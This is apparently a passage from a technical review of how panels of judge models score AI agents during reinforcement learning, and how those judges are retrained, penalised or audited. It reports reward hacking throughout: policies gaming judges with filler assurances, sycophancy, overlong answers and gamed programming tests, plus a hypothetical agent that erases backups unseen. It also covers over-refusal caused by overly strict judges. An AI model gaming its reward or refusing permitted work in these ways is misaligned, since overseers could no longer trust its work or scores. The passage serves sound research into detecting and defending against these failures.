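Using judges that were pretrained differently also helped in reinforcement learning, but some bad habits persisted with every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to be helpful, the share of its answers that were lists rose to about 50%, although only 8% of the preferred answers in the data were lists. Summaries roughly doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

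The ensemble members had all learned to favor these features and continued to favor them far outside their training data. Their scores agreed there, so a disagreement penalty would have been small. Agreement among judges is therefore weakest as evidence when the behavior is absent from all of their training data.

The two studies also differ on which rule works best. Coste and colleagues found clear advantages for the conservative rules, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues found small differences overall, with the plain average usually at or near the top. In Coste and colleagues' study, the average did poorly only with noisy labels, which suggests that conservative rules help most when individual reward models make large errors that the others don't share. Conservative rules can't correct an error that every model makes.

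### How many independent judges a panel contains

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether a panel of models from different companies avoids shared errors, using nine models from seven model families. The judges decided how two sentences were related, for example whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people.

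The number of independent judges that k correlated judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured ρ = 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. The first five provided most of the benefit.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where less than one would be expected if their errors were independent. More complex voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel, even when they could use the correct answers.

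These were chosen to include items on which people disagree, so the exact figure may not apply to judgments of harm. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found high correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they made forecasts on 568 questions. By the same formula, three such judges are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some of that correlation may come from answers that had leaked into the models' training data.

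*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows why an error shared by every judge can't be detected from the scores alone. If every judge rates a response 0.3 too high, the scores are the same as if the response were 0.3 better and every judge were right. Disagreement is zero in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a program's check or a person's label.

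They also tested the combination rules on school arithmetic problems. Five judges scored up to 32 answers from a small model, and they kept the answer with the highest combined score. Averaging the five scores picked a correct answer 10.0% of the time, while the worst-case rule and the disagreement penalty each did so 10.8% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Using all five judges raised the rate by 2.8 points over the typical single judge and clearly reduced how much the scores overstated the chosen answer's quality. The model rarely solved these problems, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the rules.

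### Panels as the reward in training

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy against a panel of judges. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter base model, solved arithmetic problems, and the judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct. When the policy served as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed with further training while the reward kept rising. The policy had started to fill its answers with empty assurances that they were correct.

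Adding three fixed judges from other model families made the reward smoother, but the late collapse still happened because the policy found formulaic reasoning that most of the judges accepted. This happened even though the panel averaged the logarithms of the judges' probabilities, so a single low score reduced the reward more than it would in an ordinary average. For example, three scores of 0.98 and one of 0.01 have a mean of 0.74, but averaging their logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.31.

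Giving the judge a few correct answers helped more than adding judges. When Rentschler and Roberts returned to the single judge and showed it the correct answer on 1% of the training problems, the collapse disappeared, and accuracy was only slightly lower than when they showed it the answer on 10%. This suggests that a few reliable checks can help more than several extra judges, although the task had unambiguous answers, which agent safety often lacks.

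*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* shows the opposite error, in which a panel rejects good behaviour. The researchers trained two chat models to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". The judges had no answer key and were set to be strict so the models would learn not to guess. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three judges from other developers also rejected it between 76% and 88% of the time.

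One error the judges shared was rejecting correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. The training set contained only twelve such questions that the model answered correctly, and a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of those answers. After training, the two models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known, on questions that weren't in the training set. With a single judge, the figures were 82% and 98%, so the vote hardly helped.

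The problem did not show up in overall accuracy or the number of refusals. In agent training, a panel might similarly flag nearly every deletion, including harmless ones. The agent could then stop cleaning up files while its overall refusal rate looked normal. A developer who adds a veto should therefore measure false alarms for each kind of legitimate action as well as misses for each kind of harm.

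### What safety judges miss together

The most direct evidence on safety comes from the Jev study by Lee and colleagues, who gave the 267 harmful responses from their test of Jev to two other classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard. When each classifier could mark the same share of responses as uncertain, Jev confidently missed 30, Llama-Guard-3 missed 29 and WildGuard missed 33. Of the 30 that Jev missed, Llama-Guard-3 also missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors had been independent, each would have shared only three or four misses with Jev.

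Jev and Llama-Guard-3 each missed about 11% of the harmful responses, including 5.6% that both missed. If their errors were independent, both would have missed only 1.2%. This overlap is very close to the earlier example of two judges that each miss 10% and share half of their misses. Adding Llama-Guard-3 would therefore have helped, but much less than its own error rate suggests.

Stronger judges also missed most of the harm that survived training. Lee and colleagues had people label responses from late in two runs, and the labelers found ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them. Two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught the same one.

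Ten cases are too few to estimate the catch rate reliably. At 95% confidence, a judge that catches one of ten could have a true rate as high as about 45%. The human labellers also disagreed about many borderline cases. Still, the result gives no reason to expect a more capable judge to automatically catch what a cheaper one misses.

### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Delegation is mainly a way to save money. A cheap judge scores everything, and an expensive one sees only the uncertain cases. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined an 8-billion-parameter reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers. The reward model compared two responses and returned an estimated difference in quality, d, and an uncertainty, u, which grew as the pair became less like its training data. The rule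 was

use d if u ≤ threshold, otherwise use DeepSeek-R1's verdict

On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, the small model was right in 87.3% of cases. Sending DeepSeek-R1 the 42.5% of cases with the most uncertainty raised accuracy to 91.6%, almost as good as sending it every case (92.3%). Sending it the same number of cases chosen at random gave 89.1%, so the uncertainty estimate identified many of the errors.

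The gain in training was smaller. Xu and colleagues used the combined reward to train a chat model and delegated 18.3% of the comparisons. The model's win rate on a set of difficult requests was 29.8%, compared with 28.1% without delegation and 28.5% with random delegation. The benchmark measures the quality of answers, so these results provide little evidence about safety.

Delegation has a simple limit. If the first judge confidently passes a share c of harmful rollouts and sends on a share u, and the second judge misses a share m of those, then

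total share of harm missed = c + u · m

Even a perfect second judge, with m = 0, does not change c, which was 11.2% for Jev before training. Raising Jev's confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.99 would have cut c to 1.9%, but Jev would then have delegated 63% of all responses instead of 19%.

A second judge was useful for the responses on which Jev was unsure. Among those responses in the same human-labelled sample, GPT-4o-mini caught seven of the nine harmful ones and GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight. However, GPT-4o-mini also flagged 58% of the harmless ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 26%.

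Those false alarms may explain the results Lee and colleagues got when they trained with GPT-4o-mini as the second judge. The table gives the percentages for the two seeds of each setup. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the policy refused.

| Policy and reward | Successful attacks on HarmBench | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Jev alone | 4.0 and 15.3 | 25.6 and 15.7 |
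| Llama, with delegation | 2.3 and 9.7 | 49.7 and 39.3 |
| Qwen, Jev alone | 5.3 and 4.7 | 47.8 and 76.9 |
| Qwen, with delegation | 6.0 and 23.7 | 74.3 and 17.7 |

On Llama, delegation clearly raised over-refusal, but the improvement in safety was within the margin of error. The Qwen results were erratic. The run with little over-refusal was about as easy to attack as the untrained model (23.7% against 24.0%).

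Delegation can also increase what the policy gains by moving into the first judge's blind spot. Suppose Jev gives a harmful response a 20% probability of harm. Under Jev alone, that response earns 0.80 and a version that Jev rates at 6% earns 0.94, a gain of 0.14. With delegation, the second judge catches the first version and gives it 0, while the 6% version passes unchecked and still earns 0.94. The gain is then 0.94, almost seven times as large. Missed harm rose in both Llama runs with delegation but fell in both Qwen runs, and none of these changes was significant, so the effect is only a possibility.

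Xu and colleagues' uncertainty measure might reduce this problem, since cases that look unfamiliar can go to the second judge even if the reward model strongly prefers one response. It would not help with harm that looks like ordinary safe work from the training data. Also sending the second judge a random sample of confident passes would cover both kinds of case, but only where the second judge recognizes the harm.

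### Choosing judges that differ usefully

Changing the random seed or the prompt is the easiest way to get a second judge, but probably the least useful. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other designs that save computing power, such as putting several scoring layers on one shared model or adding a small set of weights for each judge. The judges in these designs still share a pretrained model, however, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that different pretraining gave the greater benefit.

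Choosing models from different developers is a practical substitute for pretraining new ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers if they shared a developer or architecture, or were similar in size. One pair, a text model and a version of it adapted for images, gave the same wrong answer in 97% of cases where both were wrong. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even across developers. A panel of the most accurate judges may therefore share more errors than its mix of developers would suggest.

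Training the judges on different data should help too, particularly when one has a known weakness. If a judge passes harmful changes to settings, a second judge trained on labelled examples of such changes is more likely to catch them than another general-purpose model. Different training data should also help when a judge is used to measure overoptimization. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models showed less overoptimization than one that had not seen those preferences.

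The most promising way to make judges differ is to give them different evidence. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* used one of its judges, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, both with and without the correct answer. Without it, the judge accepted so many wrong answers at its normal threshold that training brought little improvement, and at stricter thresholds the trained models lost former capitals. When the judge had the correct answer, the trained models improved and lost none of the capitals.

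One judge could read the agent's full rollout while another compares the state of the laptop before and after. The second judge would detect that the old backups were gone, even if the settings change looked harmless in the transcript. A third could be given the tool calls and their results without the agent's explanations, so persuasive reasoning could not influence it. These combinations still need testing on agents, and a state comparison works only if the simulation records the part of the environment where the damage occurs.

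Before training, the developer should run all the judges on the same harmful rollouts and measure the share that they all miss, separately for each behaviour. This joint miss rate replaces the single judge's miss rate in the exposure calculation. In the earlier example, behaviour B had an exposure of 2.3 wrongly rewarded rollouts per step, with a judge that missed it 30% of the time. Adding a second judge that also misses 30% would lower the exposure to 0.7 if the judges' errors were independent, but would leave it at 2.3 if both missed the same rollouts.

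The programming experiments by Wong and colleagues suggest that the overlap can grow once training starts, so the developer has to repeat the count on recent rollouts.

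## Retraining the judge on the agent's new behaviour

If every available judge misses a kind of harm, the developer has to train one to recognize it, using examples from the agent's recent rollouts. Wang and colleagues updated AgentSafeEvo's attacker and defender together, and a developer could also update the judge at intervals. However, the experiments on refreshing a judge were in chat, counselling, story writing and code, so applying their results to tool-using agents is an extrapolation.

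### The refresh loop

1. Pause training on a schedule, or earlier if missed harm rises, and save the current policy.
2. Draw a sample of recent rollouts, including many that the judge passed.
3. Have people or programs label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts.
4. Set aside some of the new labels for testing, add the rest to the earlier training data and retrain the judge.
5. Test the new version on the labels set aside, on every exploit found so far and on harmless work that resembles those exploits. If it does badly on any of these, collect more labels or change the training mix.
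6. Choose the policy checkpoint from which to resume.
7. Continue training with the new version, and start a new baseline for missed harm.

AgentSafeEvo's judge is a general model with a prompt, so in step 4 the developer could either fine-tune the model or rewrite the prompt. Both methods can overfit. The rewritten prompt in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* did much worse on the full suite than on the cases used to tune it, so step 5 needs cases that were not used in the retraining.

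The average reward will usually drop at a refresh, even if the agent hasn't got worse, because the new judge flags behaviour that the old one passed. Scoring one fixed set of rollouts with both versions shows how much of the drop comes from the judge. The same version must score all the rollouts in a GRPO group. Otherwise, the policy would learn from differences in reward caused by the change of judge.

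### How often to refresh

Developers also need to retrain the judge on a schedule, because an alarm goes off only if the reference judges or the logs detect the missed harm. An early example is Anthropic's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues repeatedly collected comparisons of answers from their latest policies and trained new reward models on these comparisons. They typically did this about once a week, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

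It makes more sense to schedule refreshes by training steps than by date, because the date doesn't measure how far the policy has moved. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, policies received at least 234 rewards for a cheating pattern before it counted as exploited. Behaviour B in the exposure example starts with 2.3 wrongly rewarded rollouts per step, so it would reach 234 rewards in about 100 steps, or sooner if it became more common. A first refresh after 50 steps would leave some margin, although the threshold came from mathematics problems and will differ for agents. Refreshing much earlier wastes labels, because the policy has hardly changed.

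### A budget of 600 labels

If AgentSafeEvo's batch size counts seeds, 50 steps produce 128,000 rollouts. A developer who can afford 600 labels can therefore check about one rollout in 213. One way to divide the labels is this:

| Rollouts to label | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random rollouts that the judge passed | 200 | Estimate how much harm it misses, including kinds nobody suspected |
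| Rollouts on which judges disagree | 250 | Find many errors quickly, both missed harm and false alarms |
| Behaviours that are quickly becoming more common | 100 | Find exploits that all the judges accept |
| Repeats of past exploits | 50 | Check that the new version still catches them |

If 1.5% of passed rollouts are harmful, the random sample will contain only about three harmful ones. If the training judge is wrong in a fifth of the disagreements, they will supply about 50 errors. Most of the useful training examples will therefore come from the disagreements, but the developer can't use them to estimate how common missed harm is, because they aren't representative of rollouts in general.

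The third group is for errors that every judge makes, and it can be found without anyone recognizing harm. A program can count which tools the agent calls and with what arguments, then compare the counts with those from an earlier checkpoint. In the laptop example, the counts would show that more and more rollouts change the backup settings. That could be a useful new skill, so a person still has to read some of those rollouts.

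If the agent no longer produces an old exploit, the developer can recreate it by altering a good rollout. At the first refresh there may be no past exploits, in which case those 50 labels can go to the random sample. Nobody has tested this split, and it should change with experience. For example, if the random sample keeps containing harm that the other groups lack, it should get more of the labels.

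Each harmful example also needs a harmless counterpart. A judge that sees only destructive changes to settings may learn to flag every change to settings. Bai and colleagues had a related problem because their crowdworkers, when trying to provoke harmful answers, picked the more harmful of two responses. The data therefore contained little information about what a very good response would look like. Many of the resulting policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. For the laptop agent, a good counterpart would be a rollout in which the agent checks that a second backup exists before shortening how long the tool keeps old copies.

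### Who should label

The old judge can't label its own training data, because it would repeat the mistakes the refresh is meant to correct. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a system in which the model's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator. The survey concludes that external human preferences remain necessary.

Labelling with a stronger model is cheaper than labelling with people, but the model may share the old judge's mistakes. In the Jev study, Jev missed ten harmful responses late in training. Either of the study's two frontier models would have labelled nine of them safe, and a new judge trained on those labels would have learned the same blind spot.

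As with judges, giving a labeller more evidence may help more than using a larger model. If a program labels the erased backups by comparing the laptop's files before and after the agent's run, people can concentrate on harms that leave no clear trace in the simulated environment, such as a misleading message to a colleague.

### How much old data to keep

A judge retrained only on new rollouts may lose the ability to recognize harms that the agent has stopped causing, and the agent could then return to them. The usual precaution is to keep all the earlier training data. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to this kind of training, adds every new batch to the data already collected. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, the developers of Llama 2 started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout.

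The judge may also barely change if the new labels are a small share of the training data. For example, 600 labels added to 30,000 make up only 2% of the total. The developer can repeat the new examples or give them more weight, then use the tests in step 5 to check that the judge hasn't become worse at anything else. If the judge's probability is used as the reward, the developer also needs to check its calibration on the random sample, because the selected rollouts contain far more errors than usual.

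### Where to restart the agent

The three-behaviour example shows how much a refresh can achieve and why the choice of checkpoint matters. Training against the original judge at β = 0.2 raised missed shortcuts from 4% to 26.8% of rollouts. Suppose the new judge catches three quarters of the shortcuts that the old one missed, and training restarts from the original policy. That policy's shortcuts now divide into 19% caught and 1% missed. With the same rewards as before, the exponential formula gives

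missed = 0.01·e⁵ / (0.80·e³ + 0.19·e⁰ + 0.01·e⁵) ≈ 1.48 / 17.74 ≈ 8.4%

The table shows missed harm at the end of training, as a percentage of all rollouts, for three penalty strengths.

| Judge and starting point | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge, original policy | 9.5 | 26.8 | 73.2 |
| New judge, original policy | 2.5 | 8.4 | 41 |
| New judge, trained policy | 5.6 | 40 | 97 |

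In the last row, the developer keeps the trained policy and measures the KL penalty from it. At β = 0.2, the new judge misses a quarter of the 26.8%, so the second run starts with missed harm in 6.7% of rollouts, compared with 4% in the first. Training amplifies it again, to 40%, which is higher than before the refresh even though the judge has improved. If the penalty is still measured from the original policy, the formula gives 8.4% from either starting point, but a real network that starts from the trained policy may not reach that level.

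Even when training restarts from the original policy, the harm that the judge misses reaches 41% at β = 0.1. Refreshing the judge makes the shortcuts it misses a quarter as common at the start, but they still get more reward than careful work. Weakening the penalty from β = 0.2 to about 0.12 is enough to restore the old ratio of missed shortcuts to careful work.

If a second refresh caught three quarters of the remaining missed harm, missed harm would fall to 2.2% at β = 0.2 and about 15% at β = 0.1. But the second refresh would probably catch less than the first, because two versions of the judge have already missed the remaining shortcuts.

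### Repeated retraining in chat models

Bai and colleagues began retraining because their reward models were least reliable on high-scoring answers, which were rare in the data, and the latest policies could supply more of them. Each round, they trained new reward models and new policies instead of continuing with the old ones. Because reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of a policy's answers, they collected data from several saved versions of the policy at once.

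They also checked whether the fresh data helped because it was fresh or only because it added more data. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from early models, and another on the same number, drawn equally from the early models, from answers a reward model had picked as the best of several, and from recently trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The test covered only helpfulness, so it doesn't show that fresh data also reduces missed harm.

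Labels may also become harder to learn from as the policy improves. The reward model from the end of the project picked the preferred answer 74% of the time on the early models' answers, but only 67% on those from the recently trained policies.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how overoptimization changes over several rounds. They used AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for simulating human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters and most reward models had 70 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters played the part of the human labellers. In each of four rounds, it labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps against a new reward model. Wolf and colleagues compared these options, in most cases with eight random seeds:

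| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the reward model | Newest round only; all rounds; an equal sample from each round, with the total size unchanged | Using all rounds worked best |
| Reward for the policy | Newest reward model; mean or minimum of all reward models; one model with their averaged weights | Little difference with the small models |
| Starting policy | Original policy; latest policy; a mixture of old and new weights | The original policy was the most robust |

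The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score shrank with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero at such distances with all three data options, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. The gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

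The newest-round option used the same number of labels as the first round and still did much better, so fresh examples helped in their own right. The equal sample did only slightly better than the newest round alone. The larger advantage of keeping everything therefore probably came mostly from having up to four times as many labels, and less from remembering old behaviour. (The small policies in this experiment may also have had few old exploits worth returning to.)

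Combining the reward models from different rounds did not work as well as combining their data. Wolf and colleagues came close to the result with all the data only when they used reward models with 160 million parameters, where taking the mean or the minimum of the models' scores nearly closed the gap by the fourth round. However, training the policy this way required running every reward model on every answer.

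Starting each round from the latest policy worked worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Its answers had become so uniform that further training had little variation to learn from. Mixing old and new weights improved results steadily on average but couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimized badly. In those runs, the KL penalty measured distance from the new starting point, as in the last row of the previous section's calculation.

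Restarting from the original policy removes the damage but discards what the agent has learned about its tasks. A reasonable compromise is to resume from the last checkpoint before missed harm began to rise and keep measuring the KL penalty against the original policy. Wolf and colleagues didn't test this. The developer would need saved measurements of missed harm to find the right checkpoint.

Ideally, repeated retraining would reach a point where training the judge on the agent's latest behaviour no longer changes the judge. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady progress towards such a point if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet that condition, so developers can't count on reaching a stable judge this way.

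Retraining is also easier in the experiment than in practice. The gold model defines what counts as a good answer, so its labels are always correct. Human labels on an agent's rollouts will contain mistakes, some of them systematic.

### Adding written penalties during training

Retraining takes time and usually interrupts the agent's training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model as it is and correct it with a changing list of written penalties. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 rollouts from the previous step along with their scores. It looks for bad habits that training is reinforcing and describes any new one in a sentence or two.

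A habit must appear in at least two groups of rollouts, and a second check discards any that an existing penalty already covers. At most one penalty joins the list each time. A smaller model then checks every rollout against the whole list, and the reward becomes

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A penalty is removed from the list once no sampled rollout triggers it. The search for new penalties runs in the background, so training doesn't have to stop.

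Baldo and colleagues tested the method by training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, either to reply as a counsellor or to write short stories. External benchmarks, scored by GLM 5.2, served as a proxy for true quality. The counselling scale runs from 1 to 6 and the story scale from 0 to 100.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Reward-model score late in training |
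|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the penalties, the reward model's score was lower and the benchmark score was higher, as expected if the penalties removed undeserved reward. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and rated the results, which could have biased the ratings towards the method, but two other models' ratings of the counselling conversations supported the same conclusion. The comparison appears to use only one run of each kind per task, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

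The penalties mostly describe habits of style, such as asking several questions at once or giving lectures the patient didn't ask for. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic". With the method, "Okay" also spread at first, and stopped only when a penalty named it.

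In the test closest to an agent's work, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and its reward was their average score. The benchmark score still declined under training with the reward model alone, but stayed high with the penalties added.

Baldo and colleagues also used the list of habits to test retraining directly. They paired responses that triggered no penalty with responses to the same prompts that triggered at least one, added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model. A new policy trained against this version still overoptimized. Its benchmark score rose and then fell as the reward kept climbing, and most of the habits that GLM 5.2 found this time were new. The reward model's test accuracy was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% before retraining, which gave no indication of these results.

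The refresh may have been weaker because each good example had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model. The new data therefore also taught the retrained model to keep the original's other preferences, including any mistakes that GLM 5.2 hadn't detected. Using new judgments from psychologists, whose annotations had trained the original, would have tested step 3 more fairly.

A developer could write penalties for harm in the same way. In the three-behaviour example, a penalty of 0.5 on every missed shortcut would recreate the concentration case, where missed harm ends at 2.9% for β = 0.2. But if the model that checks the list recognized only half of them, the other half would still earn 1.0, and missed harm would end at about 17%. Recognizing all of the behaviour therefore matters more than making the penalty large.

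The rule for removing penalties is less suitable for penalties on harmful behaviour. In the story task, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25, later removed, and had to be added again at step 45. Rambling for 20 steps does little damage, but an agent acting on real systems could erase many backups in that time, and training would reinforce the habit whether or not the systems were real. Penalties for serious harm should therefore stay on the list permanently, even though this gives the checking model more to read. The method also depends on GLM 5.2 recognizing a habit as bad, which it can do only after the habit has appeared in several rollouts.

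### Training one model to find exploits and another to detect them

Retraining and written penalties both respond to exploits the agent has already found. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for exploits before the main training begins. The method trains a language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model. It also trains a much smaller network, the Auditor, to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good responses. The Auditor takes the reward model's internal activations as input and outputs A, the probability that a response is genuine.

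The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus 0.5 × log A, minus a KL penalty. Log A is close to zero when the Auditor accepts a response and strongly negative when it flags a likely exploit, so training favours exploits that also get past the Auditor. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's latest outputs and on up to 1,000 stored older ones that were hard for it to classify.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are good, and treating them as exploits would train the Auditor on wrong labels. Beigi and colleagues therefore compare each high-scoring response with a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. They treat it as a likely exploit if it scores higher than the preferred response but its activations don't move in the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one.

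In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on the reward

reward model's score × A^γ

where γ is 2 or 3. On 500 good responses and 500 exploits with nearly the same raw score, A averaged 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps about 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps about 4%.

Beigi and colleagues tested three habits: agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy (sycophancy), writing overlong answers, and gaming the tests in programming tasks. They also included a simple refresh, in which they retrained the reward model once on the Hacker's outputs and then trained a policy against it. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

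| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward model | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate, % | 34.1 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Average length, tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programming tasks gamed, % | 3.8 | 56.9 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Programming tasks solved, % | 31.6 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

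Refreshing the judge once removed almost three quarters of the increase in sycophancy and nearly half of the increase in gaming. Retraining worked better here than it did in counselling, perhaps because the Hacker had deliberately searched for exploits and the evaluation measured the same habits the Hacker had searched for. The Auditor did better still and reduced helpfulness less, and the ranking was the same for the two other models tested.

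Beigi and colleagues attribute the Auditor's advantage to its continuous checks during training, whereas retraining is a one-time repair. But they freeze the Auditor's weights before the second stage, so it is also a fixed judge from then on. They argue that the Hacker has already exposed it to stronger attacks than an ordinary policy would produce. That may hold for exploits like those the Hacker found, but the results across tasks suggest a limit. When the Auditor was trained on gaming code and tested on another task, or the reverse, its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.62, not far above chance. An Auditor both trained and tested on gaming code reached 0.84.

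The final policy gamed 18.4% of programming tasks when the store of old exploits held 1,000 examples. Cutting the store to 250 raised this to 25.0%, while doubling it to 2,000 lowered it only to 18.1%. A modest collection of difficult cases may therefore be enough to protect against forgetting, even if a developer can't train the judge on every old rollout each time.

The method would need some changes to work with an agent's risk judge. The Auditor needs the judge's activations, which are available for an open model like AgentSafeEvo's judge but not for a commercial service like Jev. The multiplication also works only if rewards aren't negative. AgentSafeEvo's rewards can be as low as −2, and multiplying −2 by 0.04 would raise it almost to zero, so the developer would have to shift the scale first. The procedure took about 72 hours on eight GPUs for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters,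 and long tool-use rollouts would take longer.

The filter for likely exploits has a more basic weakness, because it relies on the existing preferences as a guide to what is good. If the judge was trained on labels that always marked changes to backup settings as harmless, a rollout that erases the backups may move in the approved direction, and the filter may never send it to the Auditor as an exploit. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need other remedies. For the laptop agent, that would mean labels from someone who checks whether the backups still exist.

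## How retraining the judge can fail

When a developer retrains the judge on recent rollouts, the agent's behaviour determines what the new judge can learn. If the agent has stopped deleting photographs, the rollouts contain no new examples of deleted photographs. An agent that changes the backup settings in every rollout supplies little else. The old judge's mistakes influence what the agent does, so they also shape the data meant to correct them.

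Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this retraining loop can keep a policy away from good behaviour even if every new label is correct. They call this failure alignment collapse.

### The policy leads and the judge follows

Gauthier and colleagues treat retraining as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader is the policy, with parameters θ. The follower is the judge, with parameters φ, which trains on the policy's outputs until it fits them as well as it can. If φ*(θ) stands for the parameters it ends up with, the policy's objective is

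F(θ) = J( θ, φ*(θ) )

where J is the judge's average score minus the usual KL penalty. The policy's parameters appear twice because changing the policy changes both its outputs and the judge that will later score them. By the chain rule,

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The term ∂J/∂θ is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the judge as fixed. In the product that follows, dφ*/dθ measures how far the retrained judge's parameters would shift if the policy changed slightly, and ∂J/∂φ measures how much that shift would change the policy's score. Methods such as PPO use only the ordinary gradient, even when the developer retrains the judge between rounds.

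The full gradient is the same as an ordinary policy gradient with a different reward for each output y:

effective reward(y) = r(y) + g · I(y)

Here r(y) is the judge's score for y, and I(y) is the influence of y, meaning how the judge's parameters would move if y counted slightly more in training. The vector g is the direction of movement in those parameters that raises the policy's average score. The product g · I(y) is therefore positive if training the judge on y would raise that average, and negative if it would lower it.

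### What the policy ignores

A made-up version of the laptop example illustrates this term. Suppose the judge can detect that the agent changed the backup settings, but not what it changed them to. It has to give all such rollouts the same score, w. If correct labels are 1 for safe and 0 for harmful, training sets w to the share of these rollouts that are safe, so w is 0.9 when nine in ten are safe.

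Ordinary training gives harmless changes and erased backups the same 0.9, so if erasing the backups frees more space, the task reward will make it spread. If the judge trains on squared errors, the extra term works out as the true value minus w, and the effective rewards are

harmless change: 0.9 + (1 − 0.9) = 1

erased backups: 0.9 + (0 − 0.9) = 0

Retraining always brings the average score for settings changes back to their true average, so the effective reward matches the true value. A policy that took retraining into account could therefore raise its future score only by behaving better. But if the policy follows only the current score, it fills the data with erased backups. The next judge then lowers w for every settings change, and harmless changes lose reward along with the harmful ones.

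A judge that could read the new value of the setting would score the two behaviours 1 and 0 after one refresh. The extra term would then disappear, because it is proportional to the judge's error. The argument therefore applies mainly to judges that are too simple to represent the true outcome or lack the evidence to predict it.

Gauthier and colleagues prove that retraining can fail for a very simple judge, which scores an action y (a list of numbers) by a weighted sum w · y. A penalty of strength β keeps the action from growing without limit, so the policy's best response is y = w/β, which points in the same direction as w. Retraining on that action only multiplies w by a number, so the judge never learns about any other direction, however often the developer retrains it.

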